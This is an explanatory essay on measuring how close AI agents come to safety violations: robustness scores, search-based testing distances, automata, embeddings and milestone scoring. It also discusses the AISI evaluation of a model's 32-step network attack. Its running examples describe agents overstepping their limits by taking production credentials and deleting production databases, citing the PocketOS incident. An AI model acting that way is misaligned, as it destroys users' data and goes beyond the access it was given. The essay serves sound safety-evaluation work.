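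The search for a violation can get stuck in a local minimum. A hill-climbing optimiser makes small changes and keeps those that lower robustness. It can reach a run that every small change makes safer, although a very different run would break the rule. Zhang and colleagues built a rule to provoke this. The car must either keep its speed below 100 for the first 29 seconds or keep it above 65 during the final second. To break the rule, the car has to accelerate to 100 and then brake hard. But the robustness of an "or" is the maximum of the robustness of its two parts, so progress on one part may not change the score while the search works on the other.

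Their remedy is Monte Carlo tree search, a method well known from programs that play Go. They divide the run into five time segments and the possible throttle and brake settings into 15 regions. Each branch of the tree assigns a region to one more segment. The upper level of the search picks a branch, balancing those that have produced low robustness against those it has rarely tried. A hill climber then spends 5 to 15 seconds looking for the settings in that branch that give the lowest robustness, and the result updates the scores of all the branches above. The complete tree has 813,616 nodes, and the search visits at most 40 of them before a final round of hill climbing.

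Ordinary falsification broke the accelerate-and-brake rule in 4 of 10 attempts with one standard optimiser and in none with the other two. Adding the tree search raised this to 7 or 8 of 10 with every optimiser. On another difficult rule, about sudden drops in engine speed, success rose from 0–3 attempts in 10 to 7–10. The extra exploration slowed most searches on easy rules, and on the accelerate-and-brake rule it raised the average time of a successful attempt with the best optimiser from three and a half minutes to about 13. On a rule about the fuel mixture, plain random testing succeeded in all 10 attempts and beat every guided method, with or without the tree search.

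Building the run one segment at a time takes less computation. In *Time-Staging Enhancement of Hybrid System Falsification*, Ernst, Hasuo and colleagues (2018) search for the opening segment that gives the lowest robustness, fix it, and then search for the next segment from there. With ten options for each of five segments, this means examining 50 choices instead of 100,000 complete runs. One of their rules can be broken only by holding the car's speed between 53 and 57 for twenty seconds. Without staging, three optimisers each failed to break it in all 20 attempts. With staging, they succeeded in 11, 8 and 20 attempts, but the third optimiser is deterministic, so its 20 successes count as one.

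Staging also has a drawback, because it discards openings that look safe. Ernst and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss a failure in which robustness has to fall slowly at first and quickly later. In their experiments, staging reduced one optimiser's successes on a simple speed limit from 20 in 20 attempts to 15, and another's on a harder rule from 5 to 0. For the payments agent, staging could miss a failure in which the agent first makes many small, promptly approved payments and a manager then raises the agent's spending limit. The early payments keep exposure low, so the search would drop them in favour of openings with larger payments.

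These experiments used simulators that always produce the same run from the same inputs. An agent built on a language model usually doesn't, so the same inputs can give different robustness values, and a single low score may be luck. Zhang and colleagues think their method would extend to random systems without much difficulty, but they didn't test it on any.

### Other ways to compute robustness

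Other researchers have changed the score instead of the search. Ordinary robustness measures margins in quantities such as speed or money, but often ignores margins in time. Akazaki and Hasuo give the example of an airbag that must open within 10 milliseconds of heavy braking. An airbag that opens after 1 millisecond gets the same score as one that opens after 9.99. Donzé and Maler's extension, time robustness, measures how much time was to spare.

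Akazaki and Hasuo combine the two kinds of margin with averaged operators. For "eventually within 10 milliseconds", they take the best margin reached so far at each moment and average it over the window, so earlier success scores higher. For "always", they add a softer requirement that continues past the deadline. One of their rules is that a car must not reach fourth gear in its first 4 seconds. The ordinary score is the same whether the car reaches fourth gear at 4.2 seconds or never does. The averaged version also covers the time from 4 to 10 seconds, so the search can use the fact that the first car came closer to breaking the rule. Any run that breaks the new rule in the original window also breaks the old one.

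This made the search much more successful on some rules. On the fourth-gear rule, successes rose from 0 of 20 attempts to 17. They rose from 2 of 20 to 12 on a rule about how soon the car may change gear again, and from 32 of 100 to 81 on one about keeping engine speed low for 40 seconds. But on the hardest version of a rule that combined a speed limit with an engine limit, the search succeeded in 12 of 20 attempts either way. Akazaki and Hasuo also had to keep positive and negative margins separate, because in a plain average a long safe stretch could cancel out a brief violation, and the sign would no longer show whether the run broke the rule.

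Eddeland and colleagues address masking with valued Booleans, which store a truth value and a separate, non-negative strength. When two conditions are both true with strengths $x$ and $y$, one version of "and" gives the combination a strength of

$$\frac{1}{\frac{1}{x}+\frac{1}{y}}$$

This is the formula for electrical resistances in parallel. The smaller margin has the most effect, but the larger one also counts. For the payments run, with margins of 8 and 0.5, the strength is 0.47. If the exposure margin shrinks from 8 to 1, the strength falls to 0.33, while the ordinary minimum stays at 0.5. The result depends on the units, since measuring delay in minutes instead of hours changes the original 0.47 to 6.3.

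The additive rule can also mislead. It gives the original run's six exposure margins a score of 3.49, with one unit of time between readings. A second run, with zero exposure except for a single reading of 95, has five margins of 100 and one of 5, and scores 4.0. The second run scores as safer even though it came closer to the limit, because its other margins were so large. Eddeland and colleagues describe the same effect with a longer example, and conclude from their benchmarks that the better choice depends on both the system and the safety rule.

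Another remedy is to give the search information about causes. Akazaki and colleagues use the example of a counter that goes up by one when an input lies between −0.2 and 0.2 and resets to zero otherwise. Inputs range from −1 to 1, and the failure occurs when six in a row fall within the narrower range. With random inputs, this happens about once in 15,625 tries. Robustness hardly helps, because if the sixth input falls outside that range, the counter resets and the score doesn't show the optimiser that the first five were worth keeping.

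They therefore add a rule for every step and link the rules in a Bayesian network, a diagram of which events make others more or less likely. The network shows that the counter can't reach six unless it has reached every number before that, so the search tries to break the earlier rules too. For the car with two limits, they suppose that an engineer expects the engine limit to be broken ten times as often as the speed limit. One version of their method then gives the engine rule a weight of 0.817 and the speed rule 0.082, whatever units their margins are in. They describe their experimental support as preliminary. The method also requires someone to know the causes in advance, and a wrong diagram would misdirect the search.

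### Language models as falsifiers

A language model can supply some of this knowledge. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues replace the optimiser with one. Its prompt contains the rule, the names and ranges of the inputs, and the ten most recent attempts. For each attempt, the prompt lists the robustness, the system's outputs over time, and the critical moment that determined the robustness. The model replies with new inputs, which a simulator then runs.

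OpenAI's GPT-5 mini searched for violations of 21 rules in five simulated systems, including a car's transmission and an aircraft's collision-avoidance system. It had ten searches per rule, each limited to 100 simulations. The competing tools, whose results came from a 2025 competition, had up to 1,500. Ranked by the number of successful searches and then by the average number of simulations, the language model came first on 14 rules, including two ties. On six rules, it succeeded with its first simulation in all ten searches. One of these was the speed limit of 120 in 20 seconds. Random sampling never broke this limit, and the best competing tool needed 4.8 simulations on average to break it.

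In those six results, the model succeeded on its first attempt, before it had seen a robustness value, by reading the rule and knowing what a throttle does. The results are therefore not evidence that robustness is a good guide. A test with a smaller model, GPT-5 nano, separated the effect of the robustness values from that of the rule and the input names. When the prompt gave only numbered inputs and robustness values, the model needed 25.2 simulations on average to break the speed limit and failed in one of ten searches. When the prompt also gave the rule and the input names, it needed 1.4 on average and never failed.

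Feedback mattered more for a rule that linked engine speed to vehicle speed. Given the rule and names, the smaller model succeeded in nine of ten searches and took 33.9 simulations on average. When the outputs were added, it succeeded in all ten and averaged 15.3 simulations. Adding the critical moment cut the average to 9.7. But on one rule about a line of cars following each other, the model did worse with more information, succeeding in all ten searches with numbers alone and in only seven with the full prompt.

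GPT-5 mini failed to break four of the rules in every search. The best competing tool broke each of them in fewer than 50 simulations on average, so GPT-5 mini's smaller budget doesn't explain the failures. Two of the four rules concern the car's gear, which takes only whole-number values, so robustness stays at fixed levels such as 0.5 while the inputs change. The model then can't use robustness to tell which changes bring it closer to breaking the rule. GPT-5 mini also took about 82 seconds per attempt on the transmission system, so the method suits systems whose simulations are already slow or computationally demanding.

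### A margin is not a probability

None of these scores measures how often an agent will break a rule. Suppose two payments agents each have an exposure limit of 100. The first peaks at 92 in every run, so its robustness is always 8 and it never breaks the limit. The second peaks at 70 in 99% of its runs, but it breaks the limit in the other 1%, peaking at 130. Its average robustness is 29.4, which makes it look much safer.

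To turn a margin into a probability, an evaluator has to know how much runs vary. If an agent's peak exposure averages 92 and follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8, about 16% of its runs will exceed 100. If the standard deviation is 2, only about 3 in 100,000 will, even though the average robustness is 8 in both cases. The calculation also depends on the bell curve being accurate that far from the average, which a few test runs can't confirm.

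Renganathan treats the robustness of a random run as a random variable and distinguishes its distribution from the probability that the run keeps the rule. The distribution is more useful than its average because it shows how many runs have robustness near zero. If an update to the agent changes the robustness of every run by at most 1, for example, only runs that were within 1 of zero can change from keeping the rule to breaking it, so the share of those runs limits how much the probability can change.

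Robustness partway through a run can differ just as much from the reach probability. An agent with an exposure of 92 and a hard-coded stop at 95 has a margin of only 8 but cannot break the rule. If another agent has an exposure of 60 and is certain to make its next payment, of 50, before anyone approves anything, it will break the rule despite having a margin of 40.

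## How can a single discrete act be given a distance?

An agent's unapproved payments have a margin because they add up to a number with a limit. The rule "the agent never deletes production data" contains no number. Its predicate is only true or false, so an engineer has to assign values by convention, such as 1 while the rule holds and −1 once the agent breaks it. The robustness of a run, which is the lowest value it reaches, is then 1 for every run without a deletion. Consider three attempts at the database migration:

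- In the test-copy run, the agent stays on a test server that nobody backs up. It prepares and executes a command to drop the old test tables, as instructed.
- In the connected run, the agent obtains production credentials, connects to production, copies the tables and stops.
- In the near miss, the agent obtains credentials, connects and prepares a destructive command with no usable backup, but a network fault drops the connection before it can send the command.

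Production data survives in all three, so all three have a robustness of 1, even though the last was one command away from disaster. To tell them apart, an evaluator needs information that the predicate leaves out.

### Counting unmet conditions

Software testers have the same problem in search-based testing, where they look for inputs that make a program execute a particular line. A run either executes that line or doesn't. *Automated Support for Unit Test Generation* (2021) advises against scores that return only true or false and recommends scores that give a distance to the goal. McMinn's *Search-based Software Test Data Generation* (2004) describes a distance with two parts, approach level and branch distance.

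The approach level counts the conditions controlling the target line that the run never reached. If $n$ conditions control the line and the run satisfied $m$ of them before failing one, the approach level is $n-m-1$. The branch distance covers the failed condition and measures how far its values were from satisfying it. If the condition requires $x$ to equal 42, the branch distance is $|x-42|$. If it requires $x$ to be at least 100 and $x$ is 42, the distance is 58. Testers usually add a positive constant $K$ whenever the condition is false. When a condition requires both A and B, they add the two distances, and when either is enough, they take the smaller.

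They then scale the branch distance $d$ to lie between 0 and 1 and add it to the approach level:

$$\text{score} = (n-m-1)+\frac{d}{1+d}$$

*Automated Test Generation for Scratch Programs* (2022) uses this scaling and explains that the score can mislead the search if the approach level doesn't dominate. A run that almost passed an early condition could then score better than one that passed it and got stuck at the next.

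McMinn uses an example to show why the score needs both parts. A program reaches its target only if $i$ is between 10 and 20 and $j$ is between 0 and 10. Counting conditions alone produces three flat levels, and the search moves at random on each. An early attempt to multiply the parts created false valleys where a search could get stuck. Adding the parts gives a slope that leads from each level down to the next.

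The migration's four milestones can be treated as nested conditions, each either true or false, with $K=1$. An unmet condition then always has a branch distance of 1, which scales to 0.5. The test-copy run scores 3.5, the connected run 1.5 and the near miss 0.5. Adding distances also avoids the masking that minimums and maximums cause in ordinary robustness.

To compute the score, an evaluator has to see the values inside every condition. *Search-Based Fuzzing For RESTful APIs That Use MongoDB* (2025) notes that this requires adding code to each condition. An evaluator can do that for the programs around an agent, but not for the agent's own decision to send a command, because that decision isn't a coded comparison of two numbers. The near miss therefore scores 0.5 whether the agent would almost certainly have sent the command or would have stopped to ask the user.

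By convention every condition counts as one, so nobody chooses the weights case by case. This convention is harder to apply when several routes lead to the harm. An agent that deletes the database through the hosting company's API, as happened at PocketOS, needs an access token but no database connection. McMinn describes the same difficulty in programs where routes of different lengths lead to the same line of code. Testers can count along the shortest route or the longest, and early experiments didn't settle which works better.

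### Numbers hidden behind a flag

A flag is a variable that stores only true or false. In one of McMinn's examples, a program sets a flag to true if $d$ equals 0, and a later condition checks the flag. The score depends only on whether the flag is true, so $d=1$ scores the same as $d=1{,}000$ even though it is closer to 0, and the search does no better than random testing. Testers call this the flag problem.

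Testers can fix this by rewriting the program so that the later condition checks $d$ directly. This kind of rewriting takes its name from *Testability transformation* (Harman, Hu and colleagues, 2004), which defines an algorithm for removing flags. The testers need the rewritten program only for the search and can discard it afterwards. McMinn reported that the method could not yet handle flags involved in loops.

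In the migration example, the condition "there is no usable backup" is a flag of this kind. Suppose the backup job has stalled, the hosting company deletes backups after 72 hours, and the agent has already drafted its command. With the flag, the run scores 1.5 whether the newest backup is one hour old or 71 hours old. If the evaluator rewrites the condition to compare the backup's age with 72 hours, a 60-hour-old backup gives a branch distance of 13, including $K$, and a score of 1.93. At 71 hours the score falls to 1.67, so it can guide a search toward starting the migration later.

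These scores depend heavily on the scaling. *SHIFT* (2026) uses $1-1.001^{-d}$ instead of $d/(1+d)$, which would give the two runs scores of 1.013 and 1.002. Both formulas rank the runs the same way, which is enough for a search that only compares runs. But a reader of a safety report would get a very different impression from 1.93 than from 1.013.

A true-or-false test on text also hides how close the text came to passing. *Advanced White-Box Heuristics for Search-Based Fuzzing of REST APIs* (2023) describes replacing a test of whether two strings are equal with their edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions or changes needed to turn one into the other. Arcuri and Galeotti (2021), in *Enhancing Search-Based Testing With Testability Transformations For Existing APIs*, provide rewrites for commonly used API calls. For an agent, such a distance can be meaningless. The server name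 "test-db" is four edits away from "prod-db", while "prod-db2" is only one away, even if it names a retired, empty machine.

Researchers disagree about how much flags matter in practice. Vogl, Schweikl and Fraser (2021), in *Encoding the Certainty of Boolean Variables*, repaired flags in complex Java classes. This improved the search, but the tests covered hardly any more code because conditions with flags were much rarer than expected. Sahin, Zhang and Arcuri (2025), in *Causes and Effects of Fitness Landscapes in System Test Generation*, found a bigger problem in 23 web services. They made a sequence of 1,000 random changes to a test and recorded how the score for each of 7,029 branches responded. On average, the longest stretch without a change in the score took up 82% of the sequence. Most of these flat stretches came from flags and checks for missing values. An agent's environment is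 probably more like the web services, because testers can influence its inner conditions only indirectly, through requests or tool calls.

Even a visible number can lead a search away from its target. In McMinn's example, a program sets $r$ to $1/d$, or to 0 if $d$ is 0, and the target requires $r=0$. Increasing $d$ brings $r$ closer to zero, but only $d=0$ reaches the target. The migration could have the same problem if a clean-up job deletes old backups but always keeps the newest. A search guided by the number of remaining backups would appear to progress from nine down to one and then get stuck. The real danger might be a new database for which the backup job has never run.

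### Counting transitions in an automaton

A finite automaton is a diagram with a limited number of states and arrows between them. At each step of a run, the predicates that are true determine which arrow to follow. Software can compile many temporal-logic rules into automata in which breaking the rule leads to a violating state. The distance to violation is the smallest number of arrows from the present state to the violating one. A program finds this distance by working backwards from the violating state. That state gets 0, every other state with an arrow into it gets 1, and so on.

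For "the agent never deletes production data", the automaton has two states, and the deletion leads from one to the other. Every safe run is one arrow away from violation, so the count adds nothing to the yes-or-no record. To get a graded distance, the evaluator has to write intermediate steps into the rule, for instance by forbidding the agent to pass all four milestones in order, each in a separate step. The automaton then has five states, at distances 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. The test-copy run ends at 4, the connected run at 2 and the near miss at 1. Each of these distances is 0.5 higher than the run's earlier score, because the two methods count the same conditions when every condition is a flag.

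The evaluator only needs to know whether each predicate is true at each step, but the count depends on how finely the rule divides the route. If the rule splits "connects to production" into "joins the company network" and "opens a database session", the starting distance rises from 4 to 5, although the agent is no safer. Like the fraction of milestones passed, the count does not reflect how hard each step is for the agent.

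Weights can correct this. If each arrow's length is minus the logarithm of the chance that the agent takes it, the distance from the start is 3.30, the same as $-\log_{10} h$. But this brings back the circularity of the ideal score. The shortest path also reflects only the most likely route. If a second, separate route also led to the harm in 5 of every 10,000 runs, the true distance would fall to 3.00, but the shortest path would still be 3.30.

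An automaton's state can also become outdated. Once the agent has obtained credentials, the automaton stays in the "holds credentials" state even if the company cancels them a minute later, unless the evaluator adds an arrow back to the start.

Researchers in reinforcement learning already use progress through an automaton as a reward, because a single yes or no at the end of a run teaches an agent very little. *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (Brozovich, Zhang and Ying, 2026) points out two limits: in the worst case, the automaton's size grows double-exponentially with the number of predicates, and finite automata can't count without limit. Growth of the form $2^{2^n}$ would mean more than four billion states for five predicates. Because of the second limit, no finite automaton can express "the agent restores as many tables as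 it dropped" for every possible number of tables.

They replace the automaton with a neural network that reads a partial run and predicts whether the run will satisfy the rule. They prove that the network's internal features can stand in for the automaton's state if the success probabilities of any two different states differ by more than four times the network's largest error. This condition is demanding for the migration harm. The reach probability is 0.0005 at the start and 0.0025 with credentials, a gap of 0.002, so the network's largest error would have to stay below 0.0005.

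### Editing the log

Edit distance works on lists of actions as well as on text. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions or changes that would turn the recorded run into one that breaks the rule. A program can compute it by reading through the log and tracking the fewest edits needed to reach each state of the automaton.

The near miss needs one edit, inserting the execution of the command. The connected run needs two because the agent neither prepared nor executed a command. The test-copy run also needs only two, inserting "obtain production credentials" and changing "connect to the test server" to "connect to production", because its log already contains a destructive command and its execution.

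| Run | Robustness | Approach level plus branch distance | Automaton transitions | Edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test copy | 1 | 3.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Connected | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Near miss | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The tie between the first two runs makes some sense, since an agent that confuses two servers can do terrible damage with a routine command. But the calculation changes a few actions and leaves the rest of the log unchanged. A real agent that connected to production would have seen different tables and warnings, and might never have dropped anything. The edited log can therefore represent a run that this agent would never produce.

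Edit distance gives credit for matching actions anywhere in the run. McMinn reports that this can help when testers want a program to follow a particular path. A score based on all the matching stretches gave better results than one based only on the opening stretch. In the test-copy run, however, the matching actions are the ones the agent had orders to carry out.

The evaluator sets the weight of each edit. If any edit that moves the agent to another server counts as 3 instead of 1, the test-copy run moves to a distance of 4 and the connected run stays at 2. Without such weights, safeguards distort the score. Under a rule that allows deletion only after a manager's approval, a run with an approved deletion is one edit from violation, because removing the approval breaks the rule. If the rule lists no earlier steps, a run in which the agent never went near production is also one edit away,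 because inserting an unapproved deletion breaks the rule.

The method needs a complete log, with every action sorted into a named type. If the agent deletes the database from inside a script and the log records only that it ran a script, the edit distance can't reflect the deletion.

### Distances between embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained neural network computes from an input, such as an image, so that similar inputs get similar lists. Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, use embeddings to write rules for robots that rely on cameras. Their method has four steps:

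1. An engineer picks reference images of a situation, and the network turns them into target embeddings.
2. During a run, the network embeds each new camera image, and the monitor measures its distance from the nearest target.
3. The predicate "this is the situation in the reference images" is true if the distance is no more than a threshold. Its robustness is the threshold minus the distance.
4. The usual minimums and maximums combine these margins into a score for a whole rule.

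In one of their examples, a robot's gripper must never grasp an object, and the reference images show the object ungrasped. Over four camera images, the distance from the nearest reference image rises from 0.327 to 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. Subtracting these distances from the threshold of 0.409 gives margins of 0.082, 0.035, 0.006 and about −0.02, and the gripper grasps the object in the last image. A grasp, much like a deletion, either happens or doesn't, but here the margin falls steadily beforehand.

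The experiments don't establish that the distance usually behaves this way. The monitor reports only whether the robustness is negative, and Kapoor and colleagues compare that answer with the correct one. In a simulated driving task, the monitor was correct at more than 96% of moments. For the predicate that marked entry into a danger zone, it raised an alarm in 94% of the true cases, but 31% of its alarms were false. On recordings of real robots, the monitor averaged 0.813 on the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. Qwen2-VL-2B, a small vision-language model, averaged 0.390. The monitor also got the order of events right in four of five recordings. In the fifth, different phases of the task had overlapping embeddings.

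Setting the threshold is another difficulty. Kapoor and colleagues set it with a method that guarantees, with a chosen probability, that the monitor will catch every moment in a new run when the predicate is true. Each calibration run must contain at least one such moment. By their formula, a 90% guarantee takes at least nine calibration runs and a 99% guarantee at least 99. If the predicate is the deletion itself, collecting 99 deletions from the migration agent would take about 198,000 runs. An evaluator could stage the deletions instead, but the guarantee assumes the calibration runs and the new runs come from the same distribution.

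An evaluator could apply the idea to the migration by embedding the agent's recent commands and messages and measuring their distance from logs that ended in a lost database. This would need no list of milestones, so it might catch a route that nobody thought of. But an agent that explains at length why it won't delete production data may produce text very similar to that of an agent about to delete it. Commands for the test server and for production may differ by a single word. The state of the backups affects the score only if it appears in the embedded text.

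The weights come mostly from the network's training, so nobody sets them explicitly. The engineer still chooses the network, the reference examples, the distance measure and the threshold. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that people can't yet fully interpret these predicates. An evaluator who sees the margin shrink from 0.08 to 0.03 may not know whether the agent came closer to the harm or the lighting changed.

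### Verdicts in current frameworks

Current formal frameworks for language-model agents rarely use any of these distances. In *SENTINEL*, Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025) test agents that control simulated household robots. They write safety rules in temporal logic over predicates that are true or false, such as "the microwave is on" and "there is metal in the microwave". They check whether the agent can translate a rule from English into logic, whether its plan obeys the rule, and whether its actions do. For the last check, they run the agent five times on each task and merge the runs into a tree that branches wherever the agent's actions differed. A rule counts as satisfied only if it holds on every branch.

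The result is a yes or no, and a "no" comes with a counterexample, a path through the tree that breaks the rule. In the final check, GPT-5.5 acted safely in 67.3% of runs, and both completed the task and acted safely in 51.7%. These percentages count runs and don't measure how close the safe ones came to an accident. An agent that leaves a can in a microwave that is off gets the same verdict as one that never opens the microwave.

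The yes-or-no verdicts were still useful. When Zhan and colleagues gave an agent the counterexamples and let it revise its actions, its safety rate rose by 10.8 percentage points, compared with 5.2 when a language model judged the runs. That judge mislabelled nearly 83% of the unsafe runs, either by calling them safe or by attributing the violation to the wrong part. A program could also compute a graded score from the tree, using either the number of steps from each state to the nearest violation or the share of branches that end in one. With five runs per task, though, the share could take only six values.

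The wider literature is similar. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, checking and enforcing safety rules for agents. It defines the central task as deciding whether a plan satisfies a rule, and its main measure is the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly and without breaking the rule. Thirteen of the studies use temporal logic, and only one, ProbGuard, uses a probabilistic model.

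Some of the studies already have the parts for a graded score. AgentProof compiles rules into automata and checks them against workflows whose steps are fixed in advance. It found that 55% of 18 workflows failed a rule about human approval. Counting the transitions left before a violation would take little more computation. Two other studies translate English into signal temporal logic, which has built-in margins. Zhan and colleagues suggest signal temporal logic as a future extension for speeds and forces. That would help with a robot arm that moves too fast, but a deletion would still be only true or false.

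These scores also depend on the rule being correct. On one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, GPT-4o translated only 24.8% of planning problems into formal language with the right meaning, although 96.1% of its translations were grammatically valid. Newer models did better in *SENTINEL*'s tests on household rules. DeepSeek-V3.1 was the most accurate, and 84.5% of its formulas were equivalent to the correct ones, compared with 71.4% for GPT-5.5. Even a small error can matter. If "a backup must exist before the agent deletes production data" becomes "a backup must exist at some point", an agent could pass by deleting all the data and then backing up the empty database.

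## How do milestones, partial credit and severity grades score an unfinished run?

A checklist can turn an unfinished run into a number without any formal logic. The evaluator writes down the milestones on the way to an outcome, gives each one a weight, and adds up the weights of those that the agent reached. If $m_i$ is 1 when the agent reached milestone $i$ and 0 otherwise, and the weights $w_i$ sum to 1, the score is

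$$S=\sum_i w_i\,m_i$$

*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) gives partial credit for ordinary work through its Graceful Degradation Score, which splits each task into three to six weighted subtasks and adds up the weights of those the agent completes. In one task, the agent has to repair a program that sends its database too many queries. It earns 0.25 for finding the cause, 0.35 for a repair that reduces the queries, 0.20 for leaving the data intact and 0.20 for passing the supplied tests. An agent that does everything except pass the tests scores 0.80.

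Khanal and colleagues ran ten open-source models on 396 tasks. On software tasks, the average score fell from 0.90 for jobs that take a person up to five minutes to 0.44 for jobs of two hours or more. On document processing, it barely changed, from 0.74 to 0.71. They rely on the score where full success is so rare that pass-or-fail results can't separate the models. An evaluator has a similar problem when a migration agent almost never destroys data, except that the rare event is a harm instead of a success.

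Partial credit means something different when the harm is discrete. Someone who wanted ten files converted and got eight can use the eight, but an agent that has passed three of the four milestones on the way to destroying a database has destroyed nothing. At best, its score of 0.75 shows how close the run came to destroying the database, not how much was lost.

### Order, alternatives and weights

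The formula leaves several decisions to the evaluator. The three migration runs from the previous section (the test copy, the connected run and the near miss) show how much those decisions matter.

If milestones count in any order, the test-copy run can earn credit for preparing a destructive command without a backup and for executing it, although the agent did both on a test server. With equal weights, that run scores 0.50, the same as the connected run. If a milestone counts only after all the earlier ones, the test-copy run scores 0, because the agent never obtained production credentials. But a strict order can also mislead if an agent writes its deletion script before looking for credentials. That agent would score 0 with the script finished, 0.25 once it had credentials, and 0.75 once it connected. An evaluator can avoid both problems by dropping the order and writing "on the production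 server" into every check that needs it.

When an agent can cause the same harm by alternative routes, such as the access token in the PocketOS incident, the evaluator should score each route separately and take the highest result, so that completing any listed route gives a score of 1. If the evaluator instead adds "holds an account-wide token" to the four milestones and gives each of the five a weight of 0.2, an agent that uses only the token, prepares the command and executes it scores 0.6, even though it has deleted the database.

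The weights can represent importance or difficulty, and a milestone can be high on one and low on the other. Khanal and colleagues call theirs criticality weights, which suggests importance. By that standard, executing the command should have the largest weight in the hypothetical migration, since nothing is lost until then. But if the score is meant to follow the logarithmic distance to the harm, each weight should be that milestone's share of the 3.30 units between the start and the deletion. This gives 0.21 for obtaining credentials, 0.39 for connecting, 0.30 for preparing the command and only 0.09 for executing it, because the agent executes half of the commands it prepares.

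| Run | Any order, equal weights | Strict order, equal weights | Strict order, weights from log distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test copy | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Connected | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Near miss | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.91 |

The weights in the last column come from this agent's success rate at each stage, which someone would have to measure. Multiplying such rates together to get a probability of catastrophe raises other problems.

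Finally, evaluators need a way to decide whether the agent reached each milestone. A program can check the server's log for a production connection. For a milestone that leaves no log entry, such as the agent realising that there was no backup, evaluators often use a judge model, a language model that reads the run and grades it. Khanal and colleagues use programs wherever they can, so that differences between scores come from the agents and not from the judge.

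### Keeping the marks separate

An evaluator can score a run without adding up marks. *OptionWorld* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests language models as personal assistants over 60 simulated days of insurance, housing, work and family matters. Each of eight simulated lives contains 24 issues that the assistant has to notice by itself. In one issue, an insurer lists a premium as unpaid although the bank has a receipt for it, and the assistant has to act by day 37. The outcome is all-or-nothing, and the assistant succeeds only if it resolves the issue or preserves a choice that the user would otherwise lose.

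Each issue gets six yes-or-no marks:

1. Source: the assistant opened at least one relevant record.
2. Risk: it identified the specific problem.
3. Evidence: it had already obtained the evidence needed to support that judgement.
4. Timing: it reached the supported judgement in time to respond.
5. Action: it took an action that the other party accepted and that met the rules on evidence, timing and permission.
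6. Outcome: later feedback confirmed that the action had worked.

From "risk" onwards, each mark requires the one before it. Zhang and colleagues ran each of six systems three times in every simulated life, for 576 attempts per system. The table shows the percentage of attempts that earned each mark. Its last column, which Zhang and colleagues don't use, is a plain average of the six percentages.

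| System | Source | Risk | Evidence | Timing | Action | Outcome | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | 85.1 | 80.7 | 78.5 | 77.8 | 68.6 | 61.6 | 75.4 |
| DeepSeek | 96.5 | 86.3 | 80.6 | 78.1 | 57.1 | 48.3 | 74.5 |
| Fable | 84.9 | 60.2 | 55.0 | 54.9 | 40.6 | 36.1 | 55.3 |
| Qwen | 81.4 | 63.0 | 54.7 | 54.3 | 40.8 | 35.8 | 55.0 |
| Gemini | 87.5 | 56.2 | 49.7 | 48.1 | 37.5 | 30.7 | 51.6 |
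| Grok | 86.8 | 58.9 | 50.7 | 50.2 | 28.0 | 23.6 | 49.7 |

Astra and DeepSeek are less than one point apart on the average, but Astra leads by 13 points on the outcome. DeepSeek gets partial credit for opening more of the relevant records and spotting more of the problems, but it acts on fewer of them. Its outcome rate had a standard deviation of 13 points across its three runs, so the overall gap is uncertain. Astra also led in the 275 attempts where both systems had reached a supported judgement in time, achieving the outcome in 262 of them, against 207 for DeepSeek. Part of Astra's lead may be due to its software setup, which differed from that of the other five systems.

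The separate marks also show where each system fails, which the average does not. Gemini and Grok have similar averages, but most of Gemini's attempts fail after it opens a record and before it recognises the problem. Grok recognises slightly more problems, but 128 of its 289 timely judgements led to no qualifying action. Improving the two systems would therefore require different fixes.

For a harm, the same layout would separately record whether the migration agent had access to production, whether it knew there was no backup, whether it prepared the command and whether it sent it. An agent that often reaches production but always stops there has a different problem from one that rarely reaches it but then deletes whatever it finds, even if their average scores match.

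### A 32-step attack

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, scores cyberattacks by counting milestones. In its test "The Last Ones", the model has to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Each step is a milestone, and the full takeover at the end is the discrete outcome.

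In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model averaged 22 of 32 steps over ten attempts and completed all 32 in three of them. No model had previously completed all 32. The next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

Most of the rise in the mean from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview comes from the three attempts that Mythos Preview finished. Those attempts account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so its seven unfinished attempts averaged about 17.7 steps, not much more than Opus 4.6's average. (AISI gives the mean as a whole number, so the true figure for the unfinished attempts lies between 17.0 and 18.4.) Over ten attempts, Mythos Preview completed about 60 more steps than Opus 4.6. If its three finished attempts had also stopped at 17.7 steps, the lead would have been about 17.

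A mean step count doesn't show how many attempts ended in a takeover. Ten attempts that average exactly 22 steps could include anywhere from zero to six takeovers. All ten could stop at step 22, or six could finish while the other four stop at step 7, which would be much worse for a company whose network is under attack.

The step count was still useful. Every model before Mythos Preview had a completion rate of zero on this network, so only the step count could distinguish them. The count also adds evidence when there are few attempts. Three takeovers in ten attempts against none in ten is weak evidence by itself. If the two models were equally likely to finish, and three of their 20 attempts succeeded, all three successes would be Mythos Preview's about one time in ten.

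The count also depends on how long the model is allowed to work. AISI set a limit of 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes), and Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit. Its count of 22 steps is specific to that limit, and a patient attacker could use more tokens.

Ordered milestones give the same zero to a step the model never reached as to one it tried and failed. This was a problem in a second network, "Cooling Tower", which tests attacks on industrial control systems. Mythos Preview failed to complete it, but AISI warned that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it got stuck in the office part of the network. An evaluator can address this by starting some runs at later steps.

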